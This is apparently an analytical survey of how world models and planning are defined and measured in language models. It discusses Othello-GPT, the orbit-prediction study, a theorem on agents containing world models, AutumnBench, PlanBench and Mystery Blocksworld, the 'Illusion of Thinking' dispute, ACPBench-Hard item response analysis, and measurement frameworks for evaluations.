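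Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed street maps from the routes that the networks produced. The random-walk network's map had impossible streets, some of which passed over others. A map reconstructed from correct routes, with random mistakes added at the network's error rate, was much closer to the real one, so occasional random mistakes don't explain the distortions.

Of Li and colleagues' two Othello networks, the one trained on random games did well on the tests of both compression and distinction. The one trained on championship games did badly on both, and it failed immediately when some of its moves were replaced with other legal ones. The two networks had looked similar on older tests. A network probably learns the rules more thoroughly from random games because they reach positions that good players avoid.

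### Reusing the states on a new task

Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton's laws explained those orbits and also applied to new problems, such as calculating the force between a planet and the sun. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang et al., 2025) tests whether a network that predicts orbits, as Kepler did, has also learned Newton's laws.

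They examined the network's *inductive bias*, its tendency to generalise from a few examples in one way and not another. In the corridor, a researcher would label each room 0 or 1 at random and train the network further on a few sequences with the label of the room where each ends. The researcher would then check the labels it predicts for other sequences, and repeat this with many random labellings. Before rescaling, the two scores are

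R-IB = P(same prediction | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different states).

R-IB measures whether the network makes the same predictions for inputs that share a state, and D-IB measures whether its predictions differ between states. Both are needed, because a network that always predicts 0 gets a perfect R-IB even if it has learned nothing about the rooms.

For the orbits, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the positions of planets in new systems almost perfectly (an R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

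F = G *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant. Even for our own solar system, and with 1 per cent of the true forces as training examples, its predictions were poor.

Next the researchers had a program search for the formula that best described the network's predicted forces in five samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). When they gave another learner the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

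The strange formulas may not be laws the network learned, because a program that has to fit a formula to inaccurate predictions will produce something strange. The comparison also favours the other learner. The mass of a planet much lighter than the sun hardly affects its orbit, so the network had little chance to learn planets' masses from their positions. But this can't be the whole explanation, because three of the five formulas leave out the distance *r*, which anyone can calculate from the positions in the network's input.

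Vafa and colleagues also found weak biases towards the true state in Othello. They trained new networks on 20 million games and gave them small sets of boards with random labels. Their transformer scored 0.70 for R-IB and 0.62 for D-IB, where 1 is perfect, while a transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. So learning to predict moves had not made the transformer more likely to generalise by board.

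These networks tended to treat different boards alike if the boards had the same legal moves. When the researchers trained one to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. They cite a 2024 study by jylin04 and colleagues that described the computations in an Othello network as a "bag of heuristics", meaning many separate rules of thumb.

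This result is compatible with the finding that a probe can read the board from Othello-GPT. The probe is trained specifically to predict the board, whereas a network learning a new task from a few examples could use other information in its activations, such as the legal moves or the last few discs placed. Li and colleagues showed that this kind of network can represent a board and use it to predict moves, but not that it will use the board for anything else. The difference matters in practice because the networks that did better on the inductive-bias test were also better at learning new tasks about the board, such as predicting whether black had more discs.

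### Recovering a world model from behaviour

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. By contrast, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent agent can simply react to what it senses.

The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must see the whole state, and the probabilities of an action's results must not change over time. The agent's policy gives one action for each goal and history. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching room 4 and then room 2, or a choice between sequences. Its depth *n* is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.

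The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal ψ up to depth *n*, it only has to satisfy the regret bound

P(agent achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible policy achieves ψ).

With δ = 0.1, for example, an agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time where the best possible policy would succeed 80 per cent of the time.

Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate of P, the probability that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. They show that the policy alone determines an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

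|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

Suppose the door from room 2 to room 3 sticks, so R succeeds only 70 per cent of the time. If the agent satisfies the regret bound with δ = 0.1 for goals up to depth 50, the error is at most about 0.10. If it does so up to depth 5,000, the error is at most about 0.01. Even an agent that often fails must therefore encode an accurate model if it satisfies the bound for deep enough goals.

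To extract the estimate, the evaluator gives the agent a series of goals with different values of *r*. For each goal, the agent has to go to room 2 and try R ten times, returning after each success. It can achieve the goal by getting through either at most *r* times or more than *r* times, and the evaluator can tell from its actions which option it is pursuing. If the door opens 70 per cent of the time, the chance of getting through more than six times is 65 per cent, so at *r* = 6 an optimal agent pursues the second option. At *r* = 7 it switches to the first, because the chance of getting through at most seven times is 62 per cent. The switch shows that the door opens between about 65 and 74 per cent of the time. More attempts narrow the range. An agent that isn't optimal may switch a little too early or too late, so the error depends on δ.

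The theorem doesn't apply to a short-sighted agent, whose goals depend only on the next state. To get from room 2 to room 3 in one move, R is the best action whether it works 70 per cent of the time or 7 per cent, because L never works. The agent chooses R in either case, so its choice can't be used to infer the probability. Richens and colleagues prove more generally that even an optimal agent of this kind need not encode any information about the transition probabilities.

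The taxi networks don't contradict the theorem either. In Manhattan each turn has only one possible result, so P is always 0 or 1 and the error bound is zero. An agent that satisfied the regret bound would therefore reveal the complete street map. But the taxi networks learned only one kind of goal, getting from one intersection to another, and the theorem requires competence across sequences of goals and choices between them.

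Few real agents will satisfy the regret bound for every goal, but the guarantee needs it only for a small set of test goals. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent that Richens and colleagues trained failed some goals completely. A simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals. The restriction to fully visible environments is more serious, since part of the state is hidden in most real tasks. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to remove this restriction.

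An evaluator can recover information about the environment from an agent's policy even if the agent contains no simulator. Suppose a lookup table stores the best action for every goal and history in the extraction procedure. It meets the theorem's conditions for those goals, so an evaluator can recover the door's probability from it. But the table contains only actions, and it never uses the probability that the evaluator calculates from them. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

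They also conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents". This is true if it means that an agent must acquire information about its environment to become general. But the theorem holds however the agent learned, so it doesn't show that engineers have to build a separate world model or that model-free learning can't produce a general agent. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the result as proof that general-purpose agents need world models, and trains language models to simulate the environments in which other agents act. Such simulators may well be useful, but the theorem gives no reason to think that an agent needs one.

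### AutumnBench and other recent tests

The Othello, taxi and orbit studies used networks that the researchers or their predecessors had trained for the purpose. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose models on environments the models had to learn through interaction. Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, including simple games and simulations of growing plants.

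A participant first explores a world without a goal or reward and can restart it at any time. The participant then gets one of three tasks: choosing which of six pictures fits the hidden part of a scene, noticing when a rule of the world changes, or bringing part of the grid into a target arrangement. The score depends only on behaviour, so a participant can represent the world in any way. This test is close to the definition based on reuse, except that the model usually learns from its input rather than from further training.

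Warrier and colleagues compared 517 people with five models: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. The human score was higher than every model's in all 43 worlds and on all three kinds of task. During exploration, restarts and waiting each made up about 12.5 per cent of people's distinct actions, but together made up less than 7 per cent of every model's. Claude never restarted in 31 of the worlds. When the test contradicted a rule that a model had inferred while exploring, the model often kept applying it.

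The gap between humans and models would look smaller if the human score were that of a typical participant. Twenty people attempted each problem, and Warrier and colleagues used the 80th percentile of their scores, reasoning that many online participants don't make much effort. Each model had only one attempt. A fairer comparison would give each model 20 attempts and use the 80th percentile of its scores. The models also received the grids as lists of colour names, which may have been harder to work with than pictures.

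The study also reports that scores rose with cost in 25 worlds but not in the other 18, and suggests on this basis that there are limits more computation won't fix. But its cost ranking compares five different models, so it doesn't show how any one of them would score with more computation. All five date from 2025, so their scores are poor evidence about the systems of late 2026. ARC-AGI-3, another test in unfamiliar interactive environments, has results for newer models.

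Chu and colleagues' survey gives a three-level scale for comparing such tests. A *Predictor* forecasts one step, a *Simulator* chains forecasts into longer sequences that depend on the agent's actions and follow the rules of the environment, and an *Evolver* revises its own model when evidence contradicts it. The survey applies these levels to physical, digital, social and scientific environments. On this scale, the tests that Othello-GPT passed mostly concern a Predictor, and planning in AutumnBench requires something like a Simulator. The models kept using rules that had stopped working, which is a weakness at the Evolver level. *Qwen-AgentWorld* is a Simulator of digital environments.

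### Does a world model need images or explicit simulation?

None of the four definitions requires a system to picture the world the way a person can picture a room and imagine moving the furniture. A probe can read the contents of each square from Othello-GPT's activations, but the model has no picture of a board. The survey *World Models* (2026) makes a similar point about systems with an explicit model, which have to represent only what is useful for prediction and control. A model of the corridor can leave out the colour of the walls unless a task depends on it.

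A system can also have a world model without explicit simulation, which means working through a sequence of future states. Othello-GPT meets the definition based on a represented state because it keeps track of the current board, which doesn't require predicting later ones. Richens and colleagues don't count this as a world model because they require one to predict the effects of actions. But a system meets their definition if an evaluator can recover those predictions from its policy. Chu and colleagues do require multi-step prediction for their Simulator level, though a system could do this without images or any resemblance to human imagination.

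Saying that a system has a world model is therefore a weaker claim than saying that it plans. The reinforcement-learning definitions of planning require a system to use a model to improve its choices, though the model need not be explicit, and the Sokoban networks seem to plan without an explicit one. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games has a world model by at least one definition, because it represents the board and uses that representation to predict legal moves. But it has nothing to plan for, since it has no aim that would make one legal move better than another.

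## Do planning benchmarks measure planning?

Planning benchmarks give the model a goal, which Othello-GPT lacks. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) introduced *PlanBench*, which they believed was the first benchmark built to test language models on planning. Earlier claims that models could plan rested mostly on everyday tasks, where it is hard to tell planning from recalling how people usually do such things. PlanBench instead uses domains like those in the International Planning Competition, with rules explicit enough for a program to check any answer.

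### PlanBench from 2022 to 2024

A program generates a problem in PDDL and translates it into English using fixed templates. The model gets the rules, a solved example and the new problem, and writes a list of actions. Another program converts the list back into PDDL, and a validator carries it out action by action. Any list that reaches the goal counts as correct. In an example from the paper, the validator accepts a six-action plan from GPT-4 when four actions would be enough. The plan needlessly lifts a red block off a blue one and puts it on the table.

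The main test set has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. Picking up a block and putting it down count as separate actions, so the hardest problems, which need 16 actions, take only eight moves in the sense used earlier.

Only two of the benchmark's eight kinds of question require a complete plan from scratch. The others include checking a plan, revising one after an unexpected change, and predicting the arrangement that a list of actions will produce. GPT-4 wrote a valid plan for 34.3 per cent of the problems, and the older InstructGPT-3 for 6.8 per cent. GPT-4 predicted the final arrangement correctly only 31.8 per cent of the time. A system that chose its actions by simulating their effects would have to make such predictions, so GPT-4 probably wasn't planning that way, at least not reliably. GPT-4's two scores are only roughly comparable, because predicting an arrangement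 requires writing out every fact about it, while a plan is only a list of actions.

Those scores are now out of date. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) found that the best ordinary language model of the time, LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6 per cent of the 600 problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, which wrote a long hidden chain of reasoning before answering, solved 97.8 per cent.

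On 110 larger problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and solutions of at least 20 actions, o1-preview solved only 23.6 per cent. In another test, 100 of the small problems had an added condition that made the goal impossible. The model correctly labelled the problem unsolvable in 27 per cent of cases and wrote out a full plan in 54 per cent. Its near-perfect score on the original set was therefore poor evidence of how it would perform on problems that differed only in size or in having no solution.

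### Frontier models and classical planners

PlanBench's small problems can no longer separate the strongest models. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 45 new problems in each of eight competition domains. Their Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, and some plans run to more than 1,000 actions. Each model received the rules in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes, but no tools. The researchers also ran three classical planners, giving each 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. They have since added models from 2026 to the study.

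GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 problems and GPT-4.1 solved 20. GPT-5 solved 205, one more than LAMA, a planner that earlier studies often used for comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than Scorpion Maidu, which won a track of the 2023 competition. The table compares Gemini 3.1 Pro with Scorpion Maidu and includes a version of the test in which random strings replaced all the names.

| Domain (45 problems each) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names replaced | Scorpion Maidu |
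|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34 | 31 | 29 |
| Childsnack | 44 | 40 | 23 |
| Floortile | 25 | 18 | 21 |
| Miconic | 36 | 35 | 45 |
| Rovers | 16 | 15 | 31 |
| Sokoban | 15 | 14 | 22 |
| Spanner | 45 | 44 | 30 |
| Transport | 30 | 34 | 33 |
| Total | 245 | 231 | 234 |

Gemini's lead depends on which domains the test includes. It did better than Scorpion Maidu in four domains and worse in four, and without Childsnack, Scorpion Maidu would lead by 211 to 201. But the result refutes the claim, common a few years earlier, that language models can't solve problems like these. By the classical definition, which requires only a valid sequence of actions, Gemini plans about as successfully as a competition winner.

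It is less clear what each domain tests. In Blocksworld, Gemini often used the table-first recipe, which needs no look-ahead. Its plans still passed because Corrêa and colleagues accept any valid plan. They note that language models do best in domains with repetitive patterns of action, such as Childsnack and Spanner. Success in Sokoban, where Gemini solved a third of the levels, is better evidence of look-ahead because one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

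The planner Scorpion Maidu failed on 126 problems, but nobody concludes that it can't plan. It searches, and any search with limited time and memory will fail on a large enough problem. An evaluator who treats a model's failures on large problems as proof that it doesn't plan would have to say the same of Scorpion Maidu.

Classical planners solve some of these problems in seconds on one processor, while the models need large clusters of specialised chips. This is a good reason to use a classical planner where one is available. Unless the definition of planning includes a time limit, as Sritriratanarak and Garcia's does, the difference does not affect whether the model plans.

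### The same problem in disguise

PlanBench includes a version of its main test, called Mystery Blocksworld, that keeps the problems the same but replaces the names of the blocks, actions and facts with misleading words or random strings. For example, an instruction to stack one block on another might become an instruction to forgive a violin. A classical planner doesn't use the meanings of names, so it does equally well on both versions.

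Researchers describe the purpose of this test in different ways. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) describes it as a way to see whether models use common-sense knowledge when they plan, and how much worse they do without it. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026), which still uses PlanBench, describes it as a test of whether a model recovers the underlying symbolic structure. A lower score on the disguised problems is direct evidence that familiar names had been helping, but it doesn't by itself show that the model can't work from the structure.

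The table shows how much of each model's score remained. The rows from PlanBench and those from Corrêa and colleagues use different problems, so only the last column is roughly comparable between them.

| Model | Test | Ordinary names | Disguised | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | PlanBench, 600 problems | 206 | 26 | 13% |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | PlanBench, 600 problems | 376 | 5 | 1% |
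| o1-preview | PlanBench, 600 problems | 587 | 317 | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Corrêa, 360 problems | 157 | 93 | 59% |
| GPT-5 | Corrêa, 360 problems | 205 | 152 | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Corrêa, 360 problems | 245 | 231 | 94% |

One reading of a large drop is that the model has no general ability to plan. The prompt states every rule, so a system that worked from the rules would succeed whatever the names were. Renaming is also an irrelevant change in Harding and Sharadin's sense, and a model that does worse because of it may not have been solving the stated problem.

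The other reading is that the disguise adds a demand separate from planning. The model has to keep arbitrary names apart throughout a long chain of reasoning, and if the words are misleading, it also has to ignore their usual meanings. A person who could easily stack the blocks might well make mistakes if told to "forgive violins" instead, but nobody would say they had lost the ability to plan.

In 2024 Valmeekam and colleagues tested the second reading by adding a translation to the prompt, so that GPT-4 could turn each disguised problem back into ordinary Blocksworld. GPT-4 then solved 10 per cent of the problems. If strange words had been the only obstacle, its score should have risen to near 34 per cent. This result counts against the auxiliary-demand reading but doesn't refute it, because GPT-4 still had to translate and plan in the same answer. An evaluator could separate these steps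 by having the model translate the problem in one conversation and solve the translation in another. If the score then recovered, the model's weakness would be in combining the two steps.

The first reading is still the better one for the 2023 and 2024 models that kept almost none of their score on the disguised problems, because they had the complete rules and could hardly use them. It doesn't fit Gemini 3.1 Pro, which kept nearly all its score. Gemini also wrote much more reasoning on the disguised problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. One would expect this from a system that can do the task but needs more work to do it in disguised form, and the token limit could explain some of the failures.

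Gemini 3 Pro may also have solved some disguised problems by drawing on similar ones from its training. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, though it never identified the other four domains. Recognition doesn't seem to have helped much. When the problems were disguised, the number it solved fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. Differences of a few problems may be due to chance, since it solved 39 disguised Blocksworld problems but only 35 ordinary ones.

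Gemini solved 134 disguised problems in the four unrecognised domains. This is the best evidence here that a language model can solve problems in a newly described domain, which researchers in classical AI usually expect a planner to do. However, a model can use something familiar without mentioning it in its reasoning. Testing the model on a domain invented after its training would rule that out.

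### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A dispute that began in June 2025 also centred on auxiliary demands. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size the researchers could increase step by step. One was Blocksworld, but the Tower of Hanoi attracted the most argument.

It has three pegs and *n* disks of different sizes, which start on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player has to get them all to the third peg, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move, the other *n* − 1 must be on the middle peg, and afterwards they must move again to sit on top of it. If T(*n*) is the smallest number of moves, then

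T(*n*) = 2T(*n* − 1) + 1, which gives T(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1.

Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each had to write out every move, and a simulator checked them all. The researchers analysed 25 attempts at each puzzle size and allowed Claude and DeepSeek up to 64,000 tokens. Claude solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but the models began to fail at around eight disks, and their accuracy soon fell to about zero. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although most had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning tasks.

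Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected within days. This short comment, written largely by the language model Claude Opus, argues that the failures came from the design of the test. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about ten tokens, so the list alone needs

10 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens.

For 12 disks that is 40,950 tokens, which would fit within the limit. For 13 disks it is 81,910, which wouldn't.

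A token limit can't explain a collapse at eight or nine disks, where the list of moves needs only about 2,500 to 5,000 tokens. Lawsen concedes this and suggests that models stop early by choice. The evidence is a Twitter user's rerun in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. The explanation is plausible and fits the shorter reasoning, but one quotation doesn't show how many of the failures stopping early explains.

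Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models did this with very high accuracy, using under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no exact figures and says the sample was small.

Whether printing the moves is part of planning depends on the definition. In classical AI, the list of actions is the plan, so a model that can't produce the list hasn't produced a plan. In reinforcement learning, the result of planning is a policy, and a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi gives the right move at every step, as a policy does. PlanBench includes a category of questions about plans that a short program with loops could generate. If such a program counts as a plan, a model that writes it has the plan, and printing the 1,023 moves only carries it out.

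An experiment by Shojaee and colleagues supports the second view of what went wrong. They put the solution method in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it, and performance still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They present this as a further weakness, which it is, but the instructions should have helped if the difficulty had been working out what to do. Either the models already knew the method, which is in many textbooks, or they couldn't follow it for long enough. In both cases the ten-disk score is weak evidence of how well they can find a plan.

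Random slips in writing out such a long list of moves may explain some of the failures, but not all. With a constant error rate, the first mistake should come after about the same number of moves regardless of the number of disks. Claude's first mistake came after more than 100 moves with 10 disks but before move 50 with 12. Its approach must have changed with the size of the puzzle, perhaps because it started taking shortcuts.

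Asking for a program removes the need for a long list, but the program is as well known as the puzzle, so a model can recall it without planning. An evaluator could avoid both difficulties by starting from a random legal position and asking for the next move of a shortest solution. Ten disks have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 legal positions, and the standard solution passes through only 1,024 of them, so neither a memorised list nor the usual program would be enough to find the move.

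Lawsen's other main objection concerns River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat without leaving certain people together. The Apple researchers used a three-person boat whenever there were more than three pairs. With a boat that size, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so it was an error to score models zero for failing to solve it. Lawsen goes too far in saying that models lost marks for correctly recognising that the puzzle was impossible, because the comment doesn't show how often they did. When Valmeekam and colleagues tested o1-preview on impossible Blocksworld problems, it mostly failed to identify them as impossible.

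The impossible puzzles don't explain the failures on smaller ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs and a boat for two, which can be solved in 11 crossings, and usually made its first error after about four. The solution is too short for output length to be the cause. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the model had seen few examples of this puzzle in training. If so, this failure is better evidence of the model's weak planning than the paper's better-known result, the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi.

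Newer models have written valid plans longer than the length at which models from early 2025 failed. Corrêa and colleagues report that GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 actions in Miconic, a domain about controlling a lift. That is one plan in a repetitive domain, but it is longer than the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks.

### Is planning one ability?

The dispute was partly about which component of a task a model had failed at. Because planning is hard to evaluate from start to finish, *ACPBench* (2024) is designed to test the components separately, using seven smaller reasoning tasks. A later version, *ACPBench-Hard*, has eight tasks, and models must write their own answers rather than choose from options.

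The three-block puzzle illustrates some of them. An applicability question asks which moves are legal now. A progression question asks what changes if C goes to the table. A landmark question asks for something that must become true in every solution, such as A having nothing on top of it. A reachability question asks whether something can ever become true. For instance, A can never get onto B if the table has room for only two stacks.

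In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ACPBench-Hard to examine whether one ability explains performance on all eight of its tasks. They tested 11 open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 130 questions per task. Each model answered directly and also after writing out its reasoning. Eight models also worked in a harness that let them keep notes in files. They analysed the resulting 30 combinations of model and condition as if each were a person taking an exam.

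The analysis uses *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for educational tests. In its simplest form, the chance that test-taker *i* answers question *j* correctly is

*p*ᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − *b*ⱼ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θᵢ is the test-taker's ability and *b*ⱼ is the question's difficulty. If they are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and to 88 per cent if it is two units higher. Nobody can observe either number directly, so a program estimates them by finding the values that best fit the whole table of right and wrong answers.

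This version assumes that planning is a single ability and that tasks differ only in difficulty. With two abilities, the researchers have to decide how they combine. In one version strengths add up, so being good at one thing can make up for being bad at the other. In the version that fitted best, the chances multiply:

*p*ᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ₁ − *b*ⱼ₁) × σ(θᵢ₂ − *b*ⱼ₂).

Suppose a model is three units above a question's difficulty on one ability and three units below it on the other. If strengths add up, the two cancel and the model has an even chance of answering correctly. If the chances multiply, its chance is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 5 per cent.

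The tasks fell mainly into two groups. Applicability, progression and checking a plan depend mostly on what Huang and colleagues call *operational reasoning*, which means working out which actions are possible and what they do. *Structural enumeration*, which means reasoning about everything that could happen from a given state, matters most for reachability and landmarks. Larger models were much better at operational reasoning, and writing out reasoning also helped, but neither model size nor written reasoning made much difference to structural enumeration.

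If this is right, an average planning score could rise while one part of planning hardly improves. But the evidence for exactly two abilities is thinner than the paper suggests. The two-ability model correctly predicted 86.1 per cent of answers held back from the analysis, compared with 84.7 per cent for the one-ability model. The paper also relies on a statistic called the BIC, which balances how well a model fits against how many adjustable numbers it has:

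BIC = *k* ln *N* − 2 ln *L*.

A lower result is better. Here *k* is the number of adjustable parameters, *N* is the sample size and *L* is the likelihood, a measure of fit. The published values match this formula only if *N* is nine. With any *N* of ten or more, such as the 30 combinations, the BIC would favour a single ability. Two other measures in the paper, including the one based on held-back answers, still favour two abilities.

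The researchers also tested their interpretation by experiment, which is stronger evidence than the fit alone. When they gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of what was reachable in each problem, its score on questions about reachable facts rose from 56.9 to 70.0 per cent. When it had to write a program to produce the list itself, its score fell to 35.4 per cent, so it could use the information much better than it could generate it. The list made no real difference on landmarks (52.3 per cent with it, 53.8 without), and on whether an action could ever become possible, the score rose only from 6.9 to 10.0 per cent. The label "structural enumeration" therefore fits one of the three tasks well and the others less clearly.

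Scores also depend on the answer format. On action reachability, models were right 2.9 per cent of the time when they had to produce an action, and more than 60 per cent of the time when the question was yes-or-no. Guessing would give 50 per cent on the yes-or-no questions, so that format exaggerates the ability. But the gap was equally large for applicability, which the paper counts mainly as operational. The difference in scores between tasks may be partly due to how hard it is to produce a complete answer.

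Huang and colleagues showed that planning scores can hide uneven skills in small open models. They didn't test any leading proprietary models, and they acknowledge that larger systems might reason differently, so the strongest models may not have the same weakness.

### Why scores rise together

Comparisons between benchmarks seem to suggest the opposite, that there are fewer abilities than names for them. Using data from 53 models and 56 benchmarks, Desai and colleagues found that capability benchmarks with different labels often correlate as strongly as those with the same label. Seventeen of the benchmarks tested capabilities, labelled as knowledge, reasoning, comprehension or summarisation, and only summarisation was distinct from the others.

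They checked this on individual questions with the one-ability formula given above. For each pair of benchmarks, they compared giving each model one ability for both with giving it a separate ability for each. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, separate abilities improved predictions by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. By this test, two benchmarks that are both meant to measure reasoning differ slightly more than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do.

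Across benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and the refusal of harmful requests, a shared scoring format sometimes predicted similar model rankings better than a shared concept did. Two planning tests could therefore rank models similarly partly because both use multiple choice, or differently because a program checks one and a language model grades the other.

The study had no heading for planning, so it bears on planning only by analogy. It also does not contradict Huang and colleagues, who found a second ability only when they assumed that chances multiply. When they assumed instead that strengths add up, two abilities predicted held-out answers hardly better than one.

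Such correlations do not show that one mechanism inside the models is responsible for all the correlated skills. Among children aged 3 to 15, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age. Similarly, a newer or larger language model has usually had more computation and better training data, which can improve unrelated skills at the same time.

Suppose a model's planning score is *g* + *u* and its vocabulary score is *g* + *v*. The shared part *g* comes from the scale and quality of its training, while *u* and *v* are specific to each skill and independent of each other and of *g*. If *u* and *v* have equal variance, the correlation between the scores is

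Var(*g*) / [Var(*g*) + Var(*u*)].

If the variance of *g* is three times that of *u*, the correlation is 0.75. Yet each model might use entirely separate circuits to plan and to recall words, with better training improving both. Among models with the same *g*, the correlation would be zero.

Real data show this kind of pattern. Kearns found that the dominant factor in scores from a public leaderboard was largely a proxy for the number of parameters. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) studied a more recent leaderboard and used release dates instead, because developers mostly don't publish parameter counts for the models on it. A single factor accounted for 74.5 per cent of the variation that 12 benchmarks had in common, and release date explained about half the differences between models on that factor. Removing the effect of date lowered the factor's share by only 14.9 percentage points.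 Something else therefore also makes the scores correlate, which could be a shared ability or another common cause, such as how much a developer spends on training.

The number of abilities found also depends on the method. Zhu tested whether four benchmarks based on paid work or multi-step tasks formed a separate group, and they didn't. But when Zhu predicted each of the four from the remaining benchmarks, several factors worked slightly better than one, at least with the simpler prediction methods. Benchmarks can therefore contain information that an overall score misses, even if they don't divide neatly into named abilities.

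Correlations can also miss a mechanism that all the models share. If every model in a sample searched through future states equally well, search would contribute nothing to the differences between them, so no analysis of those differences could detect it. Similarly, Desai and colleagues had to exclude four benchmarks because the best models barely outscored the average one.

Changing one model gives better evidence than comparing many. If training a model on block puzzles also improves its route-finding but not its vocabulary, the two planning tasks probably depend on something in common. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* describes a similar experiment, in which researchers trained a model with feedback from a planning program and then tested it, without further training, on arranging trips, scheduling meetings and solving logic problems. A gain on the logic problems as large as the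 gain on trips would suggest that the training had improved reasoning in general rather than planning.

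## How should a definition of planning be written for an evaluation?

Whether a gain on logic problems counts as a gain in planning depends on how the evaluator defines "planning", and the definition is easier to defend if the evaluator writes it down before seeing any results. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) gives a format for writing such a definition, adapted from a framework that Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001 for social scientists, who have long had to measure contested concepts such as democracy.

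### From a concept to a score

The framework has four levels, which the table applies to planning.

| Level | What it contains | Example for planning |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | All the meanings people attach to the word | Everything AI researchers, psychologists and others mean by "planning" |
| Systematised concept | One explicit definition, linked to things an evaluator can observe | Finding a shortest list of moves to a goal, and choosing a different first move when a later part of the problem changes |
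| Measurement instrument | The procedures that produce scores | A puzzle generator, prompts, a checker and a rule for combining results |
| Measurements | The scores | 184 successes in 200 trials |

At the second level, the evaluator lists the observable quantities that reflect the concept and says how to combine them. Suppose the quantities are success on ordinary puzzles and success after a late change of goal. A system that solves every ordinary puzzle but none of the changed ones scores 50 per cent if the evaluator averages the two, and zero if each trial counts only when the system succeeds at both. Only the second rule fits a definition under which planning requires adjusting to changes.

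Prompts and scoring code come in only at the third level. This separation helps show what people disagree about. One question in the dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking* was whether a program that prints the moves counts as a plan. That depends on the definition, so a better test could not have answered it. Models also lost marks on river crossings that have no solution. This was a fault in the instrument, and both sides could have fixed it without agreeing on what planning is. Wallach and colleagues add that people who can't read evaluation code can still help write the definition. A site manager, for example, could say whether a building schedule has to be the shortest possible or just has to survive a late delivery.

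They complain that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to an instrument. For instance, benchmarks of mathematical reasoning start from different ideas of the concept, such as general problem solving or the ability to contribute to research. Some score the final answer, while others score the correctness of each step or count redundant steps. Few give an explicit definition that would explain the choice.

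The framework also includes checks on the finished test, such as whether its scores agree with what is already known about the concept. For planning, a breadth-first search program should pass, and the simple agent without look-ahead suggested earlier should fail.

The four levels leave out the population of tasks because social scientists often start with a fixed set of data. An evaluator of AI has to add that population.

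### What a score assumes

Even with an explicit definition, evaluators still need a way to infer ability from right and wrong answers. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that this inference always relies on a theory of how ability produces performance, and that evaluators usually leave that theory unstated.

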